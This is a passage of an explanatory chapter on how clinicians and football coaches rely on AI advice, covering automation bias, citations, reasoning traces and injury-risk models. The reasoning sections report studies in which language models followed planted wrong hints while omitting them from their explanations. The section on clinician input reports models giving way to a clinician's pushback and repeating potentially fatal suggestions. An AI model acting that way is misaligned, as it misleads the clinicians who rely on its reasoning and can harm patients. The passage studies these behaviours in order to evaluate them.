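All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. Even then, radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests.

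*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to establish its credibility, and the radiologists then saw wrong suggestions in 30% of cases.

Experts resisted wrong advice better than in the mammography results in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. With so few readers,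 one or two cautious experts could account for the difference from the mammography results. Experts may also find it easier to check a mark on a particular artery than an overall category for a breast.

The older experiments are still relevant, even though AI models have improved a great deal since 2021. Humans prepared the advice in one and researchers planted the errors in the other, so both measured how people respond to bad advice, whatever its source. Better models give bad advice less often, but clinicians could find it harder to catch if they get used to a system that is nearly always right.

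### Experiments in which explanations helped

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that explanations improved accuracy in an analysis of 222 physicians and six chest X-rays. Some X-rays carried a mark showing where to find the suggested condition, while others came with written advice alone. The marks improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, bringing them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant, although the marks seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

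A mark on the suspected abnormality is much easier to use than a map of what influenced a model. If the advice is that a rib is broken and the mark is on a rib, the physician can check there. The physicians who benefited most also had the least training in where to look.

However, all of the advice in this experiment was correct, so anything that made physicians more willing to agree would have raised their accuracy, even a persuasive explanation with no useful content. The results show that marks help people accept good advice. Appropriate reliance also requires rejecting bad advice, and the experiment didn't test whether a mark in the wrong place would help physicians do that or make the bad advice more convincing.

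Doctors also improved in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of patients with lung cancer. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each reviewed ten real cases and predicted whether treatment would control the disease, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation of which inputs had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They correctly identified 87% of the patients whose disease was controlled, up from 72%, but became slightly worse at identifying the others. Because they saw the prediction and the explanation together, the study can't show how much the explanation contributed.

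More recent reviews have a similar limitation. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing AI second opinions, summarises meta-analyses from 2026 of clinicians who used language models. Clinicians with AI did better on average than those without it on several measures of diagnosis, but results varied widely and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. An average can also improve while clinicians keep accepting wrong advice, as long as most of the advice is right. In the 2023 Michigan experiment, the accuracy of clinicians shown heat maps rose 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and fell 9.1 with the biased one. At those rates, a hospital's overall accuracy would still rise if its clinicians used the biased model for up to about a third of cases, but patients over 80 would be among those diagnosed less accurately.

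### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't reliably reject wrong predictions, a system could use selective prediction, withholding predictions that seem likely to mislead and telling the clinician to decide alone. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that this could work well for diagnosing a severe lung condition from chest X-rays. Physicians were more accurate than the AI on images where the AI was unsure, and the AI was often more accurate where the physicians were unsure. Having the AI read each image first and leave the uncertain ones to physicians outperformed either alone.

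Researchers usually estimate such results by collecting decisions from humans and AI separately and combining them afterwards. This assumes that doctors who learn that the AI has withheld its prediction will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states, using the same three diseases as in 2023. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI showed all its predictions to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced the doubtful ones with a message that it "defers to you". Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the disease.

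The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or doubtful.

| Measure | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease who were given treatment for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease who went without treatment for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The fall from 62% to 50% confirms that wrong predictions do serious harm, and is about as large as the fall in 2023. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42 of every 100 cases of disease, compared with 31 when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, since a patient with pneumonia may go without antibiotics. The five-point gain in overall accuracy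 is also tentative, because the main statistical tests compared each AI group with unaided work and did not compare the AI groups with each other.

Despite the warning, some clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a disease because the AI gave no prediction for it. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Withholding the AI's whole output might avoid this second problem.

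A hospital could not expect results even this good straight away. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would sometimes show a wrong one with confidence.

Experience with AI may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, accuracy recovered fully when the AI withheld its doubtful predictions, and the rate of missed treatment was 2 points above normal, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not used it. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, which may explain its better results.

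### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposed remedy is for clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the system's advice. Gaube and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that doctors normally consult a colleague after examining the case themselves. Advice shown at the start can lead them to search for evidence that confirms it. The researchers suggested testing whether clinicians rely less on AI when it gives advice only on request.

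Several studies ask clinicians for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice, but this doesn't show that the order matters. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, physicians looked at 20 chest X-rays and recorded whether they saw a collapsed lung. They then saw the AI's marks and chose whether to order a CT scan. This shows how the AI changes decisions, but every participant followed the same order. Testing whether judging first helps clinicians reject wrong advice would require a second group that saw the AI's marks first, and enough wrong marks to compare how often each group rejected them.

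According to Bokov and colleagues, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This overall improvement doesn't establish which order leads doctors to reject more wrong advice.

Clinicians can still abandon a judgement after recording it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a rating, they cited overlooked findings and greater trust in the AI about equally often. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trusting the AI more than their first judgement.

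Training could also show clinicians the system's mistakes. The radiologists in the mammography experiment started with ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system. Gaube and colleagues propose practice cases that show a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths, but they say the best way to do this is an open question. Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment did not test any of these. None of the experiments described here included coaches.

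## Citations and reasoning traces in language-model advice

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in sentences and can add reasons and references. A doctor who asks one about antibiotics for a patient with a penicillin allergy may get a recommendation, a paragraph of reasoning and three citations. Developers have good reason to show sources because, according to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians are often sceptical of these models when they can't see how the model gathered the evidence for its conclusion. But sources could also make wrong advice more convincing.

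### How CORA finds its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), a system they built to answer questions about skin disease. CORA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant texts and gives them to a language model before it answers. For the study's exam questions, it searched passages from 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers.

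One language model runs the search, choosing which collections to use and whether to split the question into two or three narrower ones. The program then retrieves the 50 passages whose numerical representations are closest to the query's, and the search model checks whether they contain enough information. If they don't, it lists what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in total. A ranking program picks the ten best passages. Another language model uses these to write an answer and lists the ones it used.

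Chanda and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval on only the 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions for which the search model found enough information. With retrieval, GPT-5 improved only from 92.7% to 93.0%, while Gemma 3, the weakest of the five models, improved from 76.9% to 85.5%. Retrieval helped more on questions based on case reports published after the models' training ended, where GPT-5 improved from 77.1% to 80.5% and Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%.

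### The experiment with physicians

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The physician marked whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. The display highlighted relevant sentences to make checking easier, and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that their reputation would not influence the ratings. The invitations didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

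The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. Bokov and colleagues note a similar result in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, where doctors working with AI had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

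Chanda and colleagues had no group that read the guidelines without CORA's answer, so some of the gain may have come from the reading or from a second look at the question. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for difficult cases, some unaided, some with reference texts, and some with an AI system that drew on the same texts. A score out of 100 measured how fully each plan met requirements set by an expert panel. The averages were 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the texts and 66.3 with the AI. The texts alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, although the score measured the written plans, not patient outcomes.

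### Measuring reliance

Chanda and colleagues used two measures from earlier research to assess separately how physicians treated right and wrong advice. Both measures count only decisions where either the physician or CORA was initially right and the other was wrong.

Relative AI reliance applies when the physician was wrong and CORA was right. It is the share of these decisions in which the physician switched to CORA's answer:

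relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance applies when the physician was right and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer:

relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Perfect judgement would give 100% on both. The physicians made 23 harmful changes. In 17 of them, the physician gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong, out of 48 decisions where CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, but the physician changed it anyway.

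The results look very different once they are split by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's response | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

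Physicians who saw no support rejected nearly all the wrong advice, but also two thirds of the right advice. Those who saw support accepted most of the right advice and most of the wrong advice.

The physicians were reasonable to give supported answers more weight. In the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions with apparent support (84%) and in 50 of the 75 without it (67%). But the physicians reacted more strongly than this difference justified. They took CORA's right answer or gave up their own in 75% of the decisions with apparent support, compared with 25% of those without it.

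The experiment can't show that the citations caused this, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The figures for resisting wrong advice come from only 23 and 25 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, so a real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

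The test was also narrow, since all the questions were multiple-choice questions about dermatology and the physicians had no patient to examine. The answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model, which a clinic can download and run on its own computers. A stronger model would probably have given fewer wrong answers.

### What a citation can establish

A reviewer can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim drove the answer.

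Checking that a source exists is the easiest of these. A language model that writes references from memory can invent a convincing title. CORA largely avoids this problem because its answering model chooses from numbered passages in a fixed database.

Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports the claim. Three physicians rated the cited passages for 192 questions. They judged 60.6% of the passages supportive, and 80.2% of the questions had at least one supportive passage by majority vote. The raters often disagreed about individual passages. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. For the surgical patient with a mild fever, a model could cite a real guideline recommending antibiotics within an hour for septic shock, but that wouldn't show that this man has sepsis. Chanda and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which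 citations raised people's trust in AI answers even when the citations were random.

A reader can't tell from a citation whether the source influenced the answer. CORA's answering model had instructions to use only the passages it received and to list the ones it relied on, but the researchers didn't test whether it followed these instructions. Retrieval raised Llama 4's accuracy on the exam questions by only 1.4 percentage points, so the model could probably have answered most of them without any passages. Researchers could test for influence by removing a cited passage or reversing its meaning, then checking whether the answer changes.

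A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug mainly needs to know whether the cited source supports the advice. If a sound guideline recommends the drug for this patient, it matters little whether the model used that guideline to reach its answer. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system has more reason to ask how the model reaches its answers, because that determines how it will behave with future patients.

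The form of the advice can also make it easier to check. The lung cancer system that Wang and colleagues tested attaches conditions to its recommendations. For one patient with a suspected recurrence and badly damaged lungs, it put limited radiotherapy first, listed the tests that could change this, and gave palliative treatment as the fallback. A doctor can compare those conditions with the patient's record. But the researchers didn't plant errors in the advice, so the study doesn't show whether this format helps doctors reject bad plans.

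### Why written reasoning may be unfaithful

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before their answer. A model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so the steps can influence the answer. But the model may also reach an answer because of something in the question that the steps omit, and then write steps that fit that answer. Training often rewards right answers and text that people like, and a model can produce both without describing its own computation accurately.

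In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models explain their answers faithfully. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions with an added hint, such as "The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed wrong hints about as often as the others. This is strong evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the researchers knew the hint had changed the answers and the explanations often omitted it.

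In another test, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the words in the question that supported each reasoning step. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This suggests many steps were unnecessary, but a question can contain several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model used it.

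The researchers also report that removing clues corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. The correction rates are based on 8 to 14 questions per model, because the models had answered the rest correctly, and only GPT-5's result was statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell slightly after the removals.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed medical details in questions put to language models. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across 11 models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the written reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that nearly all the original answers were still defensible. But the reasoning mentioned the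 new detail only 10.5% of the time.

A model might take account of a detail without repeating it, so Xu and colleagues ran two further checks. They deleted or altered steps in the reasoning, and accuracy typically stayed about the same. They also asked models to answer without writing any reasoning, which didn't generally reduce accuracy. The results come mostly from small open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. The three commercial models in the study also kept their accuracy when the researchers damaged their reasoning, but the researchers hadn't saved the text needed to check whether it reflected the edits.

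Models trained to reason may describe their reasoning more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of general rather than medical models, cites earlier work in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others. It also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A trace can therefore reveal one kind of influence on an answer and omit another.

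Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it doesn't drive the model's answer. An unfaithful trace also misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative trace can still be useful to a doctor, because the doctor can check its claims. If it states that the patient's kidney function is normal and the latest blood test shows otherwise, the doctor has a reason to question the recommended dose. But correct steps don't show that the model used them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore argues for scoring faithfulness separately from correctness and completeness. A hospital that saves a trace for a later dispute has a record of what the doctor read, but not necessarily of how the model reached its answer.

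### Physicians trained in AI literacy

Teaching physicians about these weaknesses is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group saw unaltered recommendations, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

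Blinded reviewers scored the physicians on their possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones would be about 28 points. The errors lowered scores even though physicians were free to ignore the advice. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

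In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect the loss of three helpful recommendations, since some physicians might have missed those diagnoses unaided.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning system with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult advice from GPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

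The traffic light came from models other than the one that gave the advice, unlike a citation or a reasoning trace. That may help when one model makes a mistake that the others detect. It may work less well for naturally occurring errors than for planted ones, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistakes. The group saw the test accuracy and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped.

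### When the model has read the clinician's opinion

A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion may include a suspected diagnosis in the request. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the answer. They tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model first gave possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then did so again with a clinician's list of both, under instructions to make its own analysis and not imitate the clinician.

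The models' answers became more like an expert clinician's after they saw the expert's list. The share of runs in which they named at least three of the same diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. A separate test of GPT-4o with lists written by practising clinicians found a larger shift in diagnoses, from 8.3% to 79.4%.

Expert lists raised the chance that a model's answer included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Since those lists always contained the right diagnosis, some of that gain must have come from copying. Lopez and colleagues also made misleading lists by removing the right diagnosis and substituting next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. These lists lowered the chance of including the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini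 3 Pro.

The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading step could cause, up to death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. A doctor reading the result would see their own suggestion repeated in what appears to be an independent analysis.

The researchers also challenged each model's final diagnosis, arguing for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. The last column below shows how much a doctor could learn from a model changing its diagnosis, assuming that either the doctor or the model was right, each equally likely before the argument.

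| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Chance that the clinician is right if the model gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |

A doctor who persuaded GPT-4o therefore learned almost nothing about who was right. Persuading GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was more informative, but that model also failed to correct itself in about three quarters of the cases where it was wrong. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on the version it uses.

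When an AI agrees with a doctor, its opinion is independent only if it was formed without knowing the doctor's. Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use easily swayed models to get the model's analysis before sharing their own. Clinicians can still record their own judgement first, as long as they leave it out of the question they ask the model. CORA answered the exam questions without seeing the physicians' choices, so its answers were independent in this sense.

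This is harder with real patients because the notes that a hospital system gives the model may already contain a colleague's working diagnosis, and the wording of a question can reveal what the doctor expects. The same could happen in sport if a club doctor asked a model to confirm that a midfielder was fit to play, although none of these studies tested language-model advice in sport.

When the prompt has to include the clinician's opinion, stating doubt about it can help. With misleading lists, GPT-5 without reasoning included the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time, down from 75.5%. Stating that the clinician wasn't confident removed that loss and kept the benefit of expert lists, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs worked better against those. Across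 all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the experts' helpful steps.

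## Injury-risk models in football

Many professional footballers train in a vest that holds a satellite tracker between the shoulder blades. The tracker records how far and how fast they run, and how often they accelerate or brake. Researchers have used these records to build models that forecast injuries, some of which a coach can understand without help. Researchers have tested very few of the models at a second club.

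### Readable rules from half a season

Rossi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2018), in *Effective injury forecasting in soccer with GPS training data and machine learning*, followed 26 Italian male professionals at one club from January to May 2014. The medical staff recorded 23 non-contact injuries, counting any tissue damage that kept a player out for at least the next day. (The paper's breakdown by player adds up to 21, which is also the count in *Machine Learning for Understanding and Predicting Injuries in Football*, a 2022 review.)

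The aim was to forecast from a player's recent training whether he would get injured in the next session or match. The data covered 952 training sessions with 55 inputs each. Some inputs described that day's running, and others described patterns over several days. One of these was monotony, the mean of a player's daily loads over a week divided by their standard deviation, which is high when he does much the same every day.

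Rossi and colleagues used a decision tree, which sorts sessions by a series of yes-or-no questions. By the end of the season, the tree needed only three inputs: an index of previous injuries, a recent average of high-speed running, and the monotony of total distance. One of its rules predicts an injury when the high-speed average is above 112 metres, monotony is at most 1.78 and the injury index is between 0.03 and 0.68. Anyone on the staff can check by hand whether a player meets these conditions.

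It is hard to know how to act on the tree's rules. Another rule forecasts an injury for previously injured players whose high-speed average is *below* 112 metres, so the tree can't be read simply as advice to sprint less. Previous injury, which a coach can't change, accounts for 71% of the importance that the researchers assigned to the three inputs. Rossi and colleagues report that both rules were right every time, but this probably refers to the sessions from which the program learned them, because the tree did much worse on new sessions.

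The researchers used 30% of the sessions, only seven of which had injuries, to choose the inputs and settings. They split the rest in two, trained the tree on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated the whole process 10,000 times with different splits, which made the averages more stable, but every repetition used the same 23 injuries. On average, the tree caught 80% of injuries, and 50% of its alerts were correct.

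These results are hard to reconcile with the same table's figure of 87% for the share of injury-free sessions that the tree correctly cleared. Injuries followed only about 2% of sessions, so a tree that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 13% of the other sessions would be right in about 12% of its alerts, not 50%. Averages over many tests need not match this calculation exactly, but the gap is large, and the same calculation reproduces the table's figures for simpler forecasting methods.

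In a second, more convincing test, Rossi and colleagues retrained the tree every week on the data so far and forecast the following week, as a club would. From the sixth week on, the tree predicted 9 of 14 injuries and 56% of its alerts were correct, which implies about 16 alerts, seven of them false. With so few alerts, the true share of correct alerts could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

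The paper estimates that the club could have prevented those nine injuries and cut its injury costs by 77%. The estimate assumes that missing one session or match would have prevented each injury, which the study didn't test.

### Four seasons at Barcelona

A larger study used records from FC Barcelona's women's team from 2019 to 2023. ISGlobal (2026), the Barcelona research institute that co-led the study, dates its journal publication to 8 July 2026. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, *Informed Injury Prediction in Elite Football*, by Huth, Canal-Simón and colleagues.

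The researchers used survival analysis, a statistical method that estimates the chance of getting through each further minute without an injury. A player's predicted risk therefore always rises with the length of the session. They then calibrated the predictions, adjusting them so that players would be injured on about 5% of the days rated at 5% risk. The model combines many decision trees with a set of logistic regressions, so nobody could work through it by hand, unlike the Italian rules.

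The step from risk to recommendation is easier to follow. Staff first decide how many training sessions a match is worth. If a match is worth five sessions, missing one session is equivalent to losing 0.2 match-days. Suppose a player has a 3% risk of injury in today's session (an invented figure). Resting is then better than training if an injury would keep her out for more than 0.2 / 0.03, or about 6.7 match-days. The program calculates what share of past injuries led to longer absences than that. If the share is 60%, it recommends rest to a coach who wants to be 50% certain that resting is worthwhile, but not to one who wants to be 70% certain. For a match, the same calculation gives a threshold of 33 match-days. Only the longest absences reach that, so she would play. A coach can disagree with the value placed on a match without understanding how the model calculated the 3% risk.

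Huth and colleagues compared different types of model on 400 random splits of the data from the first three seasons. They then tested their preferred model on the fourth season, retraining it weekly.

| | Rossi and colleagues | Huth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 26 men | 34 women |
| Period | 23 weeks | Four seasons |
| Non-contact injuries | 23 | 83 |
| Share of records with an injury | About 2% of sessions | 0.62% of player-days |
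| Test on later data | Later weeks of the same season | A new season |
| Injuries caught in that test | 9 of 14 | 5 of 22 |
| Alerts that were right in that test | 56% | 5.4%, or 1 in 18 |
| Test at another club | None | None |

The table doesn't show that the older model is better, because the two studies forecast different things. Most of the injured Italian players were back within five days, while half of the Barcelona injuries lasted 23 days or more. The Barcelona figures are also for a certainty threshold of only 50%, and a coach who set a higher one would get different alerts.

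The Barcelona model ranked days by injury risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 in the new season, where guessing would score 0.5. The number of false alarms may overstate its failures. One alert would have led a player to rest two days before she got hurt, but it counted as a false alarm.

Huth and colleagues calculated that following the advice would have gained the team about 20 match-days over the season. The advice never included missing a match, so the loss was about 87 unnecessary absences from training, equivalent to about 17 match-days. The benefit came from only five injuries, and a single long absence among them could determine whether the total was positive. When the researchers required 80% or 90% certainty, the total was slightly negative. They also warn that the calculation doesn't measure the effect of resting players, because a rested player might get the same injury later.

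University of Bonn's *AI Model Improves Injury Prediction in Women's Elite Football* (2026) ranks the model's inputs by how much each improved its fit to the data. The strongest predictor was distance covered over the previous 21 days, with recent days counting for more. High-speed running and accelerations on the day came next, although a coach deciding before training would have to use planned values for those. The paper concludes from this ranking that cumulative fatigue is "the main mechanism associated with non-contact injury risk". But the trackers measured distance, not fatigue, and an input can improve a forecast without causing the injury.

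### Why most alerts are false

Injuries are rarer than sepsis was in the ward example, so a model as accurate as that alert would give a larger share of false warnings. Suppose players are injured in 2% of player-weeks, and a model flags 80% of those weeks (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). A squad of 25 over 40 weeks gives 1,000 player-weeks.

| | Injury | No injury | Total |
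|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, precede an injury. The general formula is

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

where the base rate is the share of player-weeks with an injury. The coach would get almost three alerts a week, and on average fewer than one a fortnight would be right. For half of them to be right at the same sensitivity, the model would have to clear more than 98% of the injury-free weeks.

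The share of alerts that are right depends as much on the period each prediction covers as on the model. *A Frequency-Aware Dual-Stream Deep Learning Framework for Athlete Workload Monitoring* reports that injuries typically occur in 2% to 6% of player-game observations. At 6%, about a third of the hypothetical model's alerts would be right. In the new Barcelona season, injuries occurred on only 0.58% of player-days. The Barcelona model correctly gave no alert on about 98% of injury-free days, but only 1 in 18 of its alerts was right.

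An alert with a 14% chance of being right is still informative, because it means the player's injury risk is seven times the usual level. It could justify a conversation with him or a quick strength test. Leaving him out of a match is a much more drastic response, and in 86 of 100 such cases he would not have been injured that week anyway.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

A coach who gets an alert will want to know the reason. Many studies use SHAP, the attribution method from the chapter's opening examples, to explain alerts. SHAP uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a risk model, they divide the difference between one player's prediction and a baseline among the model's inputs.

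In an invented example, a model predicts an injury risk of 4% at baseline, 7% for a player with high running distance alone, 5% for one with poor sleep alone, and 10% for one with both. High running distance adds 3 percentage points if it is considered first and 5 if it is considered after poor sleep. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 4 points.

| Order | Added by distance | Added by poor sleep |
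|---|---|---|
| Distance, then sleep | 7 − 4 = 3 points | 10 − 7 = 3 points |
| Sleep, then distance | 10 − 5 = 5 points | 5 − 4 = 1 point |
| Average | 4 points | 2 points |

The two shares add up to 6 points, exactly the difference between 10% and 4%. For any number of inputs, the value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than j. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the prediction using only the inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when j is added to S, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With 55 inputs there are too many sets to calculate separately, so software uses shortcuts or estimates the result.

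The answer also depends on the comparison group. *Machine learning in knee injury sequelae detection* explains that the software measures each contribution against a baseline set by a background group. If that group were teammates who had all run just as far, the baseline would be 7%, distance would contribute nothing, and poor sleep would contribute 3 points. A coach might draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations, although both correctly describe the same prediction.

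### Why the shares don't tell a coach what to change

With a normal running distance, the model's prediction would fall from 10% to 5%, a drop of 5 points, although the explanation lists "distance: 4 points". The Shapley value is smaller because it gives poor sleep half the credit for the extra risk when the two occur together. It therefore doesn't show how much a normal distance would lower the player's risk, even within the model.

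The prediction also does not show how reducing the distance would affect the player's body. Players who cover the most ground over three weeks often play every match, so they also travel more, have less time to recover and take more knocks. If the matches cause the injuries, shortening training would lower the distance and the risk score without protecting anyone. It could even leave a player less fit for the next match. The example also compares only "high" distance with normal distance, so it gives no estimate for a cut of 10% or 20%.

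*A Narrative Review for a Machine Learning Application in Sports* claims that interpreting a model lets coaches adjust training and so reduce injury risk. But *Towards High-Accuracy Athletic Injury Predictions Using a First-Principles Modelling Approach* points out that cutting training or matches also has drawbacks. Coaches therefore need evidence that the adjustment reduces injuries. To find the effect of a 20% cut in running distance, researchers would have to assign the cut to some players at random and compare their injuries with those of the other players.

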